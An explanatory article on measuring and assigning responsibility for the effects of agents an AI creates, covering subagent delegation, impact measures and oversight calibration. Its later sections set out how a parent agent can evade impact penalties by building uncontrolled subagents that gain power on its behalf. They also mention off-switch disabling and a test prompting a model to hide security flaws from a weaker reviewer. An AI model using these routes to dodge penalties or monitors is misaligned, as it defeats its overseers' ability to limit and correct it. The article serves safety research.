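# Holding an AI accountable for the downstream effects of agents it creates

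## What does it mean for an AI to create another agent?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses those steps itself. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can create other agents by starting copies of its own model and giving each a share of the work, or by training a new model and handing its job over to it. A parent agent is a system that launches, builds or instructs another system. A created agent is any system that a parent agent launches or builds and that then chooses its own actions.

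Anyone measuring how much an agent changes the world, or how responsible it is for a harm, has to decide whether to count the actions of the agents it creates. Similar questions have long come up in other fields. Environmental assessors decide whether the houses people build along a new road count as effects of the road. Courts decide whether an agent who passes a client's business to a second agent is liable for the second agent's mistakes.

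One example can serve for most of the discussion. A firm asks agent A to cut what it spends on data storage. A launches three workers and instructs each to find and delete data the firm no longer needs. A also writes a clean-up script and leaves it running every night. Because the job will come up again, A trains a small, cheap model to take it over next month. Then one of the three workers deletes an archive that the firm had no use for but another firm relied on.

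### Subagents, successors and tools

The three workers are subagents because each does part of A's task while A still exists, and reports back. The small model is a successor because it takes over from A, which may be gone by the time the model acts. The nightly script is a tool, or subprocess, since it follows fixed steps and makes no choices.

The difference between helping and taking over appears in everyday commercial software. In OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs*, a manager agent can call specialist agents "as tools" and keep ownership of the reply, or it can make a "handoff", which gives the specialist control. A customer-service agent that hands a refund request to a refund agent has given itself a successor for the length of that conversation.

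AI agents can now train models too. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on one high-end processor to improve a small language model by post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for versions tuned by the models' own developers. By November *TrainExplorer* (2026), a system of several agents, had reached 39.02 on the same benchmark. In *Athanor* (2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents with eight processors each trained a small open model without research advice from humans. These are tests of skill, and the trained models do not take over anyone's job.

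*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a closer case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored close to the released version on ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends this to a series of agents. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to work out how to make Agent N+1 safe, and the humans hand over more of the work each round. Theorists use the term "robust delegation" for the problem of building a successor that stays true to its maker's purposes.

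Successors tend to have more than one maker. In the storage example, A acts on the firm's behalf and starts from a base model that a company trained. It is therefore unclear how much of the successor is attributable to A, even before considering the successor's effects.

### Where a tool ends and an agent begins

Most people would readily hold A responsible for whatever the nightly script does. Responsibility for what the workers do is harder to assign, because a worker made its own choices between A's instruction and the archive going missing. A's responsibility therefore depends largely on which of its creations are agents.

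*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the most careful test of whether a system is an agent. It defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right in search of cheese, which is on the right nine times in ten. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn of the change, the mouse starts going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

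Suppose the storage company changes its prices so that deleting a file costs more than keeping it. The nightly script would continue deleting files, but a worker that read about the new prices would probably stop. By this test, the script is a tool and the worker is an agent, as most people would have guessed.

The small model is a harder case. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater has been rewired to cool the room. The thermostat fails the test because it carries on as before. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose behaviour no longer adapts once training ends. A language model can still react to what it reads, so A's small model might pass by itself, or only in part. To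 the extent that it fails, its agency lies in the training process, and because A ran the training, A cannot credibly point to the model as an independent party.

Software practice further blurs the line between creating an agent and calling a tool. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from the rudimentary outsourcing that a "system subroutine" could handle. Yet OpenAI provides a function that wraps an agent as a tool, so that another agent can call it like any other program. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes launching a worker as a tool call. A worker there can leave a command running in the background after its own turn ends. A code reviewer without editing tools can still change files through the command line, so a created system's label and official list of powers don't settle what it is.

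### How current systems launch workers

Claude Code is a fair example of ordinary practice in 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude reads a short description of each kind of worker available, decides when to delegate, and writes the worker a task message. The worker normally starts with a fresh context, so it doesn't see the user's conversation with Claude or the files Claude has read, though it usually sees the project's standing instruction files. It does the task and sends back a summary.

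In the case of the missing archive, suppose the firm had mentioned the other company to A in passing, and A had left that out of the task message. The workers could then have known about it only if the standing files covered it. If they didn't, A would have caused the gap in the workers' knowledge, even though the harm came from a worker's choice.

Workers can also launch workers. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of workers below the main conversation and 20 workers at a time, with no limit on the total over a session. If each of A's three workers launched three more, and each of those did the same, A would have 39 descendants (3 + 9 + 27) but would have instructed only three of them. OpenAI offers developers a similar arrangement for its GPT-6.2 models, in which a root agent creates a tree of subagents that share its model and tools. Three subagents can run at a time unless the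 developer raises the limit, and there is no fixed limit on the tree's depth or the total number of subagents. Each subagent's name shows its line of descent, as in "/root/reviewer/tester".

It is ordinary for an AI to launch a batch of workers with identical instructions. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, includes a command that launches one worker for every row of a spreadsheet, all from one template. Workers in Codex inherit the restrictions that the user has set for the parent. According to the guide, Codex launches workers only when the user asks, but later OpenAI documentation says that ChatGPT may delegate suitable work on its own initiative at the highest setting, "Ultra". In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the pattern as "widely supported" among coding agents.

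An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and a delegation chain runs from the principal to the agent to any further agents. In the example, the chain runs from the firm to A to the worker. Real chains can have several parties at the top. OpenAI lists itself, the developers who build on its models, and the users when it explains how its models should rank conflicting instructions. An agent also does not necessarily have all the authority of those above it in the chain. A Claude Code worker takes direction from the agent that launched it, but a message from that agent does not count as the user's approval for an action that needs permission.

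Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent tends to carry out, with little scrutiny, any request that breaks no hard rule. In a long chain of such agents, a small misunderstanding at the top can reach the bottom unquestioned. For example, the instruction "Delete what the firm no longer needs" seems harmless, but it ignores the needs of everyone outside the firm.

### Three reasons to count

We can count effects to score a plan before the AI acts, to assign responsibility after a harm, or to decide which person or company pays. The same facts can give a different answer for each purpose.

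Suppose each of A's three workers has a 1% chance of deleting something worth $1 million to an outsider. Before the launch, the expected loss to outsiders is 3 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $30,000. This expected loss could go into an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an agent changes the world. Designers usually subtract that score from the agent's reward. The expected loss can be based only on what A could know or estimate before the launch, so it would still be $30,000 if all three workers then did their jobs perfectly.

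Once a worker has deleted the archive, the loss is $1 million, and the question is whose act caused it. We can now consider facts that nobody had beforehand, such as which worker deleted the archive, what A had told that worker, and whether the worker ignored a warning. The other two workers had the same instruction, which complicates the question. If one of them would have deleted the archive an hour later anyway, the first worker's act made no difference to the outcome, but it seems odd to excuse that worker for that reason.

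Payment also differs from blame. A owns nothing, so it can't pay, however much it is to blame. The firm that set the task, the company that supplied A, or an insurer has to pay instead. Contracts can require someone who did nothing wrong to pay. The payments also have to add up to the sum the victim receives, whereas two parties can each be fully to blame for the same loss.

Tomašev and colleagues treat risk, accountability and liability separately. In their account, delegation starts with a risk assessment. An agent that accepts a task remains accountable for all of it and cannot excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. Liability follows the contracts, so a client who loses money through a subcontractor's failure claims from the contractor, who then claims from the subcontractor. That works for people in the chain of contracts, but the firm that lost its archive may have no contract with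 any of them.

### The dilemma

Whoever designs the formula for A's score must decide how much of what A's creations do should count. If the formula penalizes A only for files that A deletes itself, A can empty the entire storage system by launching a worker with the right instruction, and its only penalty will be the small one for the launch. This requires no ill will. An agent that seeks a high score will tend to take whichever route carries the smallest penalty, and under this formula that route is to create another agent to delete the files.

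Suppose instead that A is accountable for every downstream effect, with no time limit. The small model keeps deleting files month after month, and it may eventually train its own replacement. A is rewarded only for this month's work, but each later month adds to its penalty. If the monthly penalty stays constant, the total will eventually exceed any reward A could earn, however small the monthly amount. Avoiding training models doesn't solve the problem, because the firm will still spend the money it saves on storage, its suppliers and rivals will respond, and those effects have no natural end either. The penalty for almost any useful act would outgrow its reward, so A would do best to refuse the job.

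Some stopping point has to lie between the two. Tomašev and colleagues suggest one for liability, called a firebreak. At set points in a chain, an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible acts, such as deleting a database. This kind of rule would have made A answer for its workers or check with the firm before they deleted anything, but it would not have given A a figure to weigh before launching them. It also fits the small model badly, because by next month A may no longer exist to answer for what the model does.

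## How do impact measures score what an AI does?

A liability rule gives an agent no figure to weigh before it acts. Impact measures do. They come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much of a numerical reward as it can. Almost all of them have the same form:

score = task reward − weight × impact

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two tasks. In the first, a robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Going round takes only a little longer, so even a modest penalty for breaking the vase makes the detour worthwhile. In the second, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty. The designer gets the right behaviour in both cases without writing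 a rule about vases or eggs.

To score impact, a designer has to choose a baseline, which is an imagined course of events to compare the world with, and a way to measure the difference. Krakovna and colleagues call this measure the deviation, and they show that each choice can go wrong independently of the other.

### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the world as it stood when the agent started. Suppose a robot is crossing a restaurant on an unrelated errand while a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner. Once the diner eats the sushi, the world no longer matches its starting state, and the robot is penalized for something it didn't do. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this baseline did so under two of the three deviation measures. In the storage example, the firm's staff change files all day, and A could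 improve its score by locking them out.

The inaction baseline is the world in which the agent has done nothing since the start. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) use a version in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. To give that event a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. With this baseline, the robot is no longer penalized when the diner eats the sushi, because the diner would eat it whether or not the robot was on.

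This baseline fails when the agent's job is to prevent something. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The robot therefore scores best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this behavior offsetting.

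*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this problem with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, it is also off the belt in the baseline, so the robot gains nothing by breaking it.

In a later interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Krakovna described a case where the stepwise baseline goes wrong. A robot opens the front door to go shopping. From the next step on, the baseline includes the open door and any wind or burglars that come through it. Closing the door now counts as an impact, while leaving it open adds no further penalty. Krakovna favoured this baseline in 2018 but has since come to prefer something closer to the plain inaction baseline, combined with a task reward that the robot loses if it breaks the vase. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field,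 Naiff and Goel (2023) see merit in a compromise that compares the agent's plan with inaction over a short window. The robot would then close the door behind it but would have no reason to reverse old changes that people have come to rely on.

Both kinds of inaction baseline depend on a definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give outside a toy world. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise baseline would therefore not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. In the storage example, the nightly script keeps running while A does nothing, so after the launch the script's deletions are part of A's stepwise baseline.

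### Three measures of the difference

Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world by a huge list of unrelated facts, an idea they call "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the facts, because the AI estimates how likely each combination of values is if it is on and if it is off. The impact is the largest gap between the two:

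impact = max over all combinations V of |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off)|

Using probabilities has the advantage of not penalizing accidents that nobody could foresee. If an AI serves a wavering voter apricots for breakfast and so tips a close election, the measured impact is low, because the AI could not have predicted the result.

However, the maximum is a poor choice for a long list. If the list consisted of ten fair coins, an AI that forced one of them to land heads would change no combination's probability by more than 1 in 1,024. With billions of facts, even a certain and serious change to one of them would barely affect the score. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could also work, and Naiff and Goel restate it to measure the largest change in any single fact.

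Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts lost options. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already in it and shrinks with every step the agent would need to get there. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach scores 0. The impact is the average loss over all states:

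impact = average over all states s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the actual state)

A cruder measure would score only how hard it is to return to the baseline. It would give the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since the agent can't return in either case. Relative reachability also counts how many states the agent puts out of reach. In a toy world with ten states, all within reach at baseline, and ignoring the discount, pushing a box against a wall might put one state out of reach and score 0.1, while pushing it into a corner might put six out of reach and score 0.6. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the corner.

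Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent one or more auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task. Q_aux(action) is the total future reward the agent could expect on an auxiliary goal if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With one auxiliary goal, the formula is:

score = reward − (λ / Q_aux(nothing)) × |Q_aux(action) − Q_aux(nothing)|

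Here λ (lambda) is the weight on impact. Suppose A is considering giving itself administrator rights over the storage system, which would raise its Q_aux to 0.9, compared with 0.6 if it does nothing. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is (0.5 / 0.6) × 0.3 = 0.25. If the rights add less than 0.25 to A's task reward, A scores higher without them.

An action that lowered Q_aux from 0.6 to 0.3 would receive the same 0.25 penalty. Turner and colleagues also penalize an agent for becoming more capable because an agent that is about to be switched off can raise its Q_aux by disabling the switch. If only losses counted, the agent would receive no penalty for doing so.

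The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that abilities tend to rise and fall together, so an agent that keeps its ability to pursue a few random goals will usually keep its ability to do what its designers really wanted. For example, a broken machine in a factory hinders almost any task there. In one of their tests, five random goals were enough.

### Effects that arrive later

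The stepwise baseline needs another change to account for delayed effects. Suppose a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end two steps later. Just after the robot acts, the vase is still intact, so comparing the two worlds at that moment shows no breakage. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes a vase on the belt, so the robot is never penalized for breaking it.

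An inaction rollout solves this by simulating two futures. In one, the robot puts the vase on the belt and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first, so the formula attributes the difference to putting it on the belt.

The correction can be large. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting a step before disabling it is worth 249, so a one-step comparison gives a difference of only 1. If the comparison instead uses a rollout in which the agent keeps waiting, the agent is shut down and the difference is 250.

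Turner and colleagues compare the two worlds at a single later moment, which is nine steps later in their tests. This can miss harm that happens after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, giving each step slightly less weight than the one before.

### Where a created agent appears in the formulas

Reinforcement learning divides the world into the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which responds to them. Once A launches its workers, they are part of the environment, like the nightly script and the firm's staff. None of the three formulas has a term for another agent's choices or abilities, so whether a creation is an agent or a tool makes no difference to the score, though it matters a great deal when we assign blame.

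A worker's acts can still affect A's score by changing the world. Under "twenty billion questions", a missing archive counts the same whether A or a worker deleted it. Naiff and Goel call the other two measures indexical because they depend on what one particular agent could do. Under relative reachability, the missing archive counts only to the extent that A itself could have reached states in which the archive existed. An indexical measure leaves out what the worker can do, so a parent agent may be able to evade it by building another agent.

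The baseline also affects how long A is penalized for a worker's effects. With the inaction baseline, the workers would never have existed, so A is penalized for the missing archive for as long as it stays missing. With the stepwise baseline, the workers exist in both worlds from the step after the launch, so the penalty for everything they do has to be applied at the launch step. Only a rollout can calculate that penalty. A nine-step rollout would include nine steps of the workers' deletions, but nothing that the small model does next month.

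A rollout also requires A to predict what its workers will choose to do. In the published tests, the agents that used rollouts had a perfect model of a tiny world. Predicting another language model's behavior over weeks of work is far harder, and an optimistic forecast would make the penalty for launching the workers too low.

Giving each worker its own impact measure would not be enough because, as Armstrong and Levinstein warn, many AIs that each have a low impact could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they describe this as a patch for one problem and say it doesn't prove there are no others.

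### From gridworlds to coding agents

The early tests used gridworlds, which are simple games on a small board. Turner and colleagues ran five in 2019. To pass, an agent had to reach its goal without wedging a box in a corner, reach its goal without bumping into a person, leave its off switch alone, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and let a passing pallet go by.

| Agent | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
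|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impact penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, no rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
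| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Turner and colleagues attributed the success to the stepwise baseline and the penalty on gains as well as losses. They expected relative reachability to pass all five games too if it had these two features. The agent could not create another agent in any of the five games.

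In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested their agent in SafeLife, a set of randomly generated worlds with billions of possible states. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network produced from random exploration. In the task with the most unpredictable worlds, their agent earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% as many side effects. On another task, it reduced side effects by only a quarter. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

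That last result is an example of a problem that Armstrong and Levinstein raised in 2015. A cautious designer would start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But the range of weights that make the AI both useful and safe might be narrow or might not exist, and the next small reduction could take the AI straight from doing nothing to being dangerous.

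Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a paper from May 2026, keep the shape of Turner's penalty and adjust λ as the agent works. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. A panel of overseers, which can be weaker models, scores every proposal. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between their score for that action and their score for the fallback. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. After each action it learns how much harm resulted, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates λ:

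new λ = old λ + step size × (harm − target rate)

With a step size of 0.3 and a target rate of 5%, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the increase from one harmful action, so the rate settles at one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm approaches the target or falls below it, even if an adversary chooses the tasks. The proof assumes that the fallback is harmless and that the panel gives every other action a score at least slightly different from the fallback's. The result holds even if the overseers are bad at spotting harm, but in that case λ rises until the agent chooses the fallback most of the time.

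A test of the method used 300 real software problems. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal patch, a medium one and a thorough one, and the minimal patch served as the fallback. With probability one half, the agent was also told to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed each patch ten times, seeing only the patch and four random files each time.

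Always choosing the thorough patch solved 29.0% of the problems and let a flaw through in 55.0% of cases. Always choosing the minimal patch solved 12.0% and let no flaws through. With a target of 5%, the new method let flaws through in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. With a target of 25%, it let flaws through in 21.0% of cases and solved 19.7%. The method controls the rate of harm well, but at the strict setting it solved only slightly more problems than always choosing the minimal patch. Overseers who could recognize the 45% of thorough patches that were clean would probably have gained much more useful work. The trade-off was milder in a text adventure game with moral choices, where a target of 15% cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

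The method could treat the launch of a worker as an action for the panel to score, but someone has to report the harm afterwards. Overman and Bayati show that if reports arrive up to D actions late, the limit on average harm after n actions rises by D/n. A delay of 30 actions could raise the limit by 10 percentage points after 300 actions. The deletions made by A's small model might be discovered at any time, so no value of D would cover them. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

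Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts Turner's penalty as one of five parts of a theoretical design for agents that accept correction.

### Rating an agent by its empowerment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggest rating the agent itself, before it is deployed, by how much it could do. One such measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information an agent can transmit, through its choice of actions, to what it later senses. If an agent can press any of four buttons and each reliably leads to a different result, it has two bits of empowerment. If all four lead to the same result, it has zero.

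Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent's impact from 0 to 1. An agent that can only observe scores close to 0. A score below 0.33 means limited impact, 0.33 to 0.67 means intermediate impact, and anything higher means comprehensive impact. Empowerment in bits can exceed 1, so it would need to be converted to fit this scale. They then combine the impact level with the kind of environment the agent works in: simulated, physical, or "mediated", where the agent affects the real world only through people. An agent with limited impact in a physical environment gets the same overall rating, 3 out of 5, as one with intermediate impact in a mediated environment. Agent A doesn't fit neatly into any of the three environments, since it deletes real files without human help but handles no physical objects.

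Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the rating is a rough guide in advance. It depends heavily on an agent's tools, so the ability to launch workers could raise A's rating before A has launched any. But we could not tell from a high rating which of A's plans is harmful.

Empowerment also has known faults as a measure of impact. Turner and colleagues object that it depends on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent could destroy one option and create another without changing its empowerment. And if we define empowerment by what the agent senses, an archive that A never looks at doesn't affect the measure. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) avoids this last fault by using records of what language agents did to estimate their influence on the underlying state of the world.

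Other researchers measure people's empowerment instead. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) treats a person as losing agency when their empowerment falls below what it would otherwise have been. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines the power of many people over time into a single objective for an AI. Measures like these could count the loss to the archive's owner whichever agent deleted it, but they need a good definition of power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows that an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment may give them wide control over things irrelevant to their goals, rather than an interface that would let them achieve every goal they might have.

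## Can an AI lower its measured impact by building another agent?

In theory it can, and under some measures it can reduce the penalty to zero. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) explains how. It covers relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and "twenty billion questions", an earlier measure that Armstrong developed with another researcher. Armstrong reasons about robots in small grid worlds and does not train an agent or run an experiment, so the paper shows what the formulas allow a clever enough agent to do, but not how likely any existing system is to do it.

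### A world with two buttons

In the main example, a parent robot can move one square each turn or stand still. It earns a reward of 1 the first time a robot steps on a blue button to the east, and the reward is worth less the longer that takes. A short corridor to the blue button runs right past a red button. A winding corridor avoids the red button but takes 28 turns. A one-way door is just in front of the blue button, so a robot that goes through can't come back. The parent can assemble three parts next to it into a second robot with the same abilities.

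The auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button. The parent has no use for this reward. The button represents power, and Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot lingering near it has a small chance of escaping into the real world.

The impact measure is a simple form of attainable utility preservation. It tracks V, the reward the parent could expect on the auxiliary goal if it pursued that goal and nothing else. Without a second robot, the best plan is to walk straight to the red button. If the button is d turns away and the discount per turn is γ (gamma), then:

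V = γᵈ

The parent starts eight turns from the red button. Armstrong doesn't specify the discount γ, but if it is 0.9, V at the start is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. One square from the button, V would be 0.9. The penalty depends on how much V differs from its baseline value.

### When the parent stands still

With the stepwise inaction baseline, a parent that does nothing matches its baseline exactly, so its penalty is zero whatever the second robot does, as long as the second robot leaves the parent able to do nothing. Armstrong shows in another of his posts from 2020, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, that this holds for every measure of the difference, including "twenty billion questions", because any sensible measure gives zero for the distance between a world and itself.

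Before the second robot starts to move, the parent builds a body without legs, programs it and attaches the legs last. Throughout this work, the parent's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there itself, so V stays at 0.43 and there is no penalty. The program tells the second robot to wait two turns and then pursue the parent's goals. Without the wait, switching on the second robot might change how fast the parent could get to the red button.

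Armstrong also describes a more general program, in which the second robot watches the parent. If the parent heads for the red button, the second robot helps or hinders it just enough to keep V unchanged. Otherwise, the second robot can act freely. V depends only on what would happen if the parent headed for the red button. The parent never does, so the program never restricts the second robot in practice.

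### Do rollouts close the gap?

A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* objected that this version of the baseline is too easy to criticize. Without rollouts, it misses every delayed effect, so an agent doesn't need a second robot to lower its measured impact.

With rollouts, the second robot's actions appear only in the simulated future where the parent builds it, not in the one where the parent does nothing, so the penalty for creating the robot would already reflect what it goes on to do. On this view, the parent can avoid the penalty only if the robots it creates achieve none of the auxiliary goals, and the designer can choose goals that any created agent is bound to achieve. The commenter gives the example of a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the robot existed.

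Armstrong replied in the comments on the same post that choosing such goals would require a general definition of a subagent, a problem he suspects has no solution. He also argued that a penalty for creating the robot works only if it is larger than the penalties for the parent's other options. Standing still forever would always incur a smaller penalty, but designers want the agent to do something, so they will set the penalty's weight low enough for some useful action to be worthwhile. An intelligent second robot can control its effects on the auxiliary goals much more finely than a clumsy single action could, so building it might be the useful option with the smallest penalty.

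The commenter replied to the first answer that the designer needs to recognize only the starting state, which doesn't require knowing what a subagent is. That works if nothing else in the world changes. But files in a busy storage system change every second, so both futures leave the starting state immediately, and the designer can no longer use the goal to tell them apart.

The two largely agreed on the second answer. The commenter accepted that the comparison with other options matters and added a reason why the parent might gain from it. In the earlier example of the car on a winding road, the car crashes if its driver does nothing, so a stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize every turn of the wheel for preventing a crash. If the parent builds a second robot to drive and then stands still, it in effect replaces that baseline with the plain inaction baseline, which does not penalize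 the turns. The commenter regarded this as a general fault in rollouts that researchers need to fix.

Armstrong looked for a program that would defeat rollouts. The second robot would protect the parent's V as long as the parent behaved as the rollout assumes, and would act without that restraint once the parent behaved differently. But the usual rollout assumes the parent does nothing, which is also what the parent really does, so the second robot can't tell the imagined future from the real one and has to stay restrained in both. In an early version, the parent spun on the spot to signal that the restraint could end. A reader called Gurkenglas pointed out that the second robot is unrestrained after a spin and restrained without one, so a rollout would attribute the difference to the spin and penalize it.

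Armstrong corrected the post and concluded that a stepwise baseline with ordinary rollouts behaves like an inaction baseline that begins when the parent creates the second robot. So the commenter was right that rollouts account for the second robot's actions, at least when they run long enough and the forecast is accurate. Whether they also account for the abilities it gains depends on how the inaction baseline handles power.

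### Gaining power through another robot

With the inaction baseline, the comparison is always with a world in which the parent never moved, and in that world V is always 0.43. Suppose at first that the formula penalizes only gains:

penalty = max(0, V − 0.43)

The parent now incurs a penalty on every turn it spends less than eight squares from the red button. Right beside the button, the penalty is 0.47 (0.9 − 0.43) times the weight the designer chose. If that weight is large, a parent working alone does best to take the winding corridor. It reaches the blue button after 28 turns, when the reward is worth 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05.

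A second robot can take the short corridor and reach the blue button in 9 turns. The parent stays at home, 8 turns from the red button, and its V never changes. Building the second robot is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns. If building it takes 5 turns, the blue button's reward is worth 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23, more than four times what the parent could earn by walking there itself.

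On its way, the second robot passes beside the red button. From there it could step on the button in one turn, so its own V would be 0.9. The formula doesn't include this value, because an indexical measure tracks only the parent's abilities.

Armstrong then removes the one-way door. The parent can now get back from the blue button to the red one, so even the winding corridor brings it too close at the end. As it goes from seven squares away to four, the penalties add up:

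(0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁷) − 4 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.53

If the parent builds a second robot and stays at home, the total penalty is zero. In this layout, every plan for pressing the blue button without a second robot has a higher penalty than the plan with one. The formula therefore gives the parent an incentive to create another agent.

### The parent has to let go

The trick fails if the second robot obeys the parent. Suppose the second robot is beside the red button and would go south if the parent shouted "go south". The parent's best plan for the auxiliary goal would then be to shout, so the parent's V would rise to 0.9 and the penalty would return. When a parent completely controls an agent it created, that agent's abilities are effectively the parent's own, and an indexical measure counts them.

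The same thing would happen in the storage example, where taking administrator rights raised A's Q_aux from 0.6 to 0.9. If A instead gives the rights to a worker that will do anything A asks, A can do nearly as much as if it held the rights itself, so the penalty is about the same. If the worker carries out one fixed plan and ignores further messages from A, A's Q_aux can stay at 0.6 and the penalty disappears. The penalty is meant to stop A from becoming too powerful, but it therefore gives A a reason to launch workers that it can't call back.

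The second robot still faces some limits. Suppose the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, so anyone using the corridor has to step on it. As the second robot approaches, the parent's best plan for the auxiliary goal is to wait for it to arrive. V rises to 1, and the penalty rises to 0.57. The parent would do better to send the second robot the long way round.

A further variation shows how narrow this limit is. Suppose the red button gives its reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The second robot can walk onto the button, wait one extra turn and walk off without triggering the reward. The parent would be penalized for crossing the button this way, because just getting close would make it more able to earn the reward. Armstrong says the parent has to follow the rule "don't increase your ability to change" the reward, while the second robot only has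 to follow the rule "don't change" it. He thinks this turns attainable utility preservation into something like "twenty billion questions".

It would be a poor version, though, because a few random auxiliary goals, or just one, offer far less protection than Armstrong and Levinstein's huge list of facts.

Armstrong's first example of the problem, in *Appendix* (2020), shows the gain in power more vividly. The parent is a robot in a very long corridor lined with alcoves. Any agent that reaches the glowing square in an alcove permanently gains the ability to teleport anywhere. Teleporting is the only way to get to the red button, so the parent's V depends on how close it is to a glowing square. It starts two moves from one. To keep V constant, it zigzags along the corridor, staying exactly two moves from the nearest glowing square, and at first the measure seems to have worked.

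Then the parent builds a second robot and stands still. The second robot steps onto a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. It is now as powerful as anything in that world can be, and the parent has incurred no penalty. If the formula penalizes only gains, the second robot can even take the parent apart, with the parent's help, so that the parent's V can never rise again. If the formula penalizes losses too, the second robot can commit to teleporting the parent to the red button in two turns whenever the parent asks, which the parent never does.

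This can happen even if the second robot has exactly the same score formula as the first, including the penalty, according to a reply in the comments on *Appendix*. Because the penalty refers to the first robot's abilities, the second robot has a reason to manage those abilities but no reason to limit its own.

### Why a penalty on lost power holds

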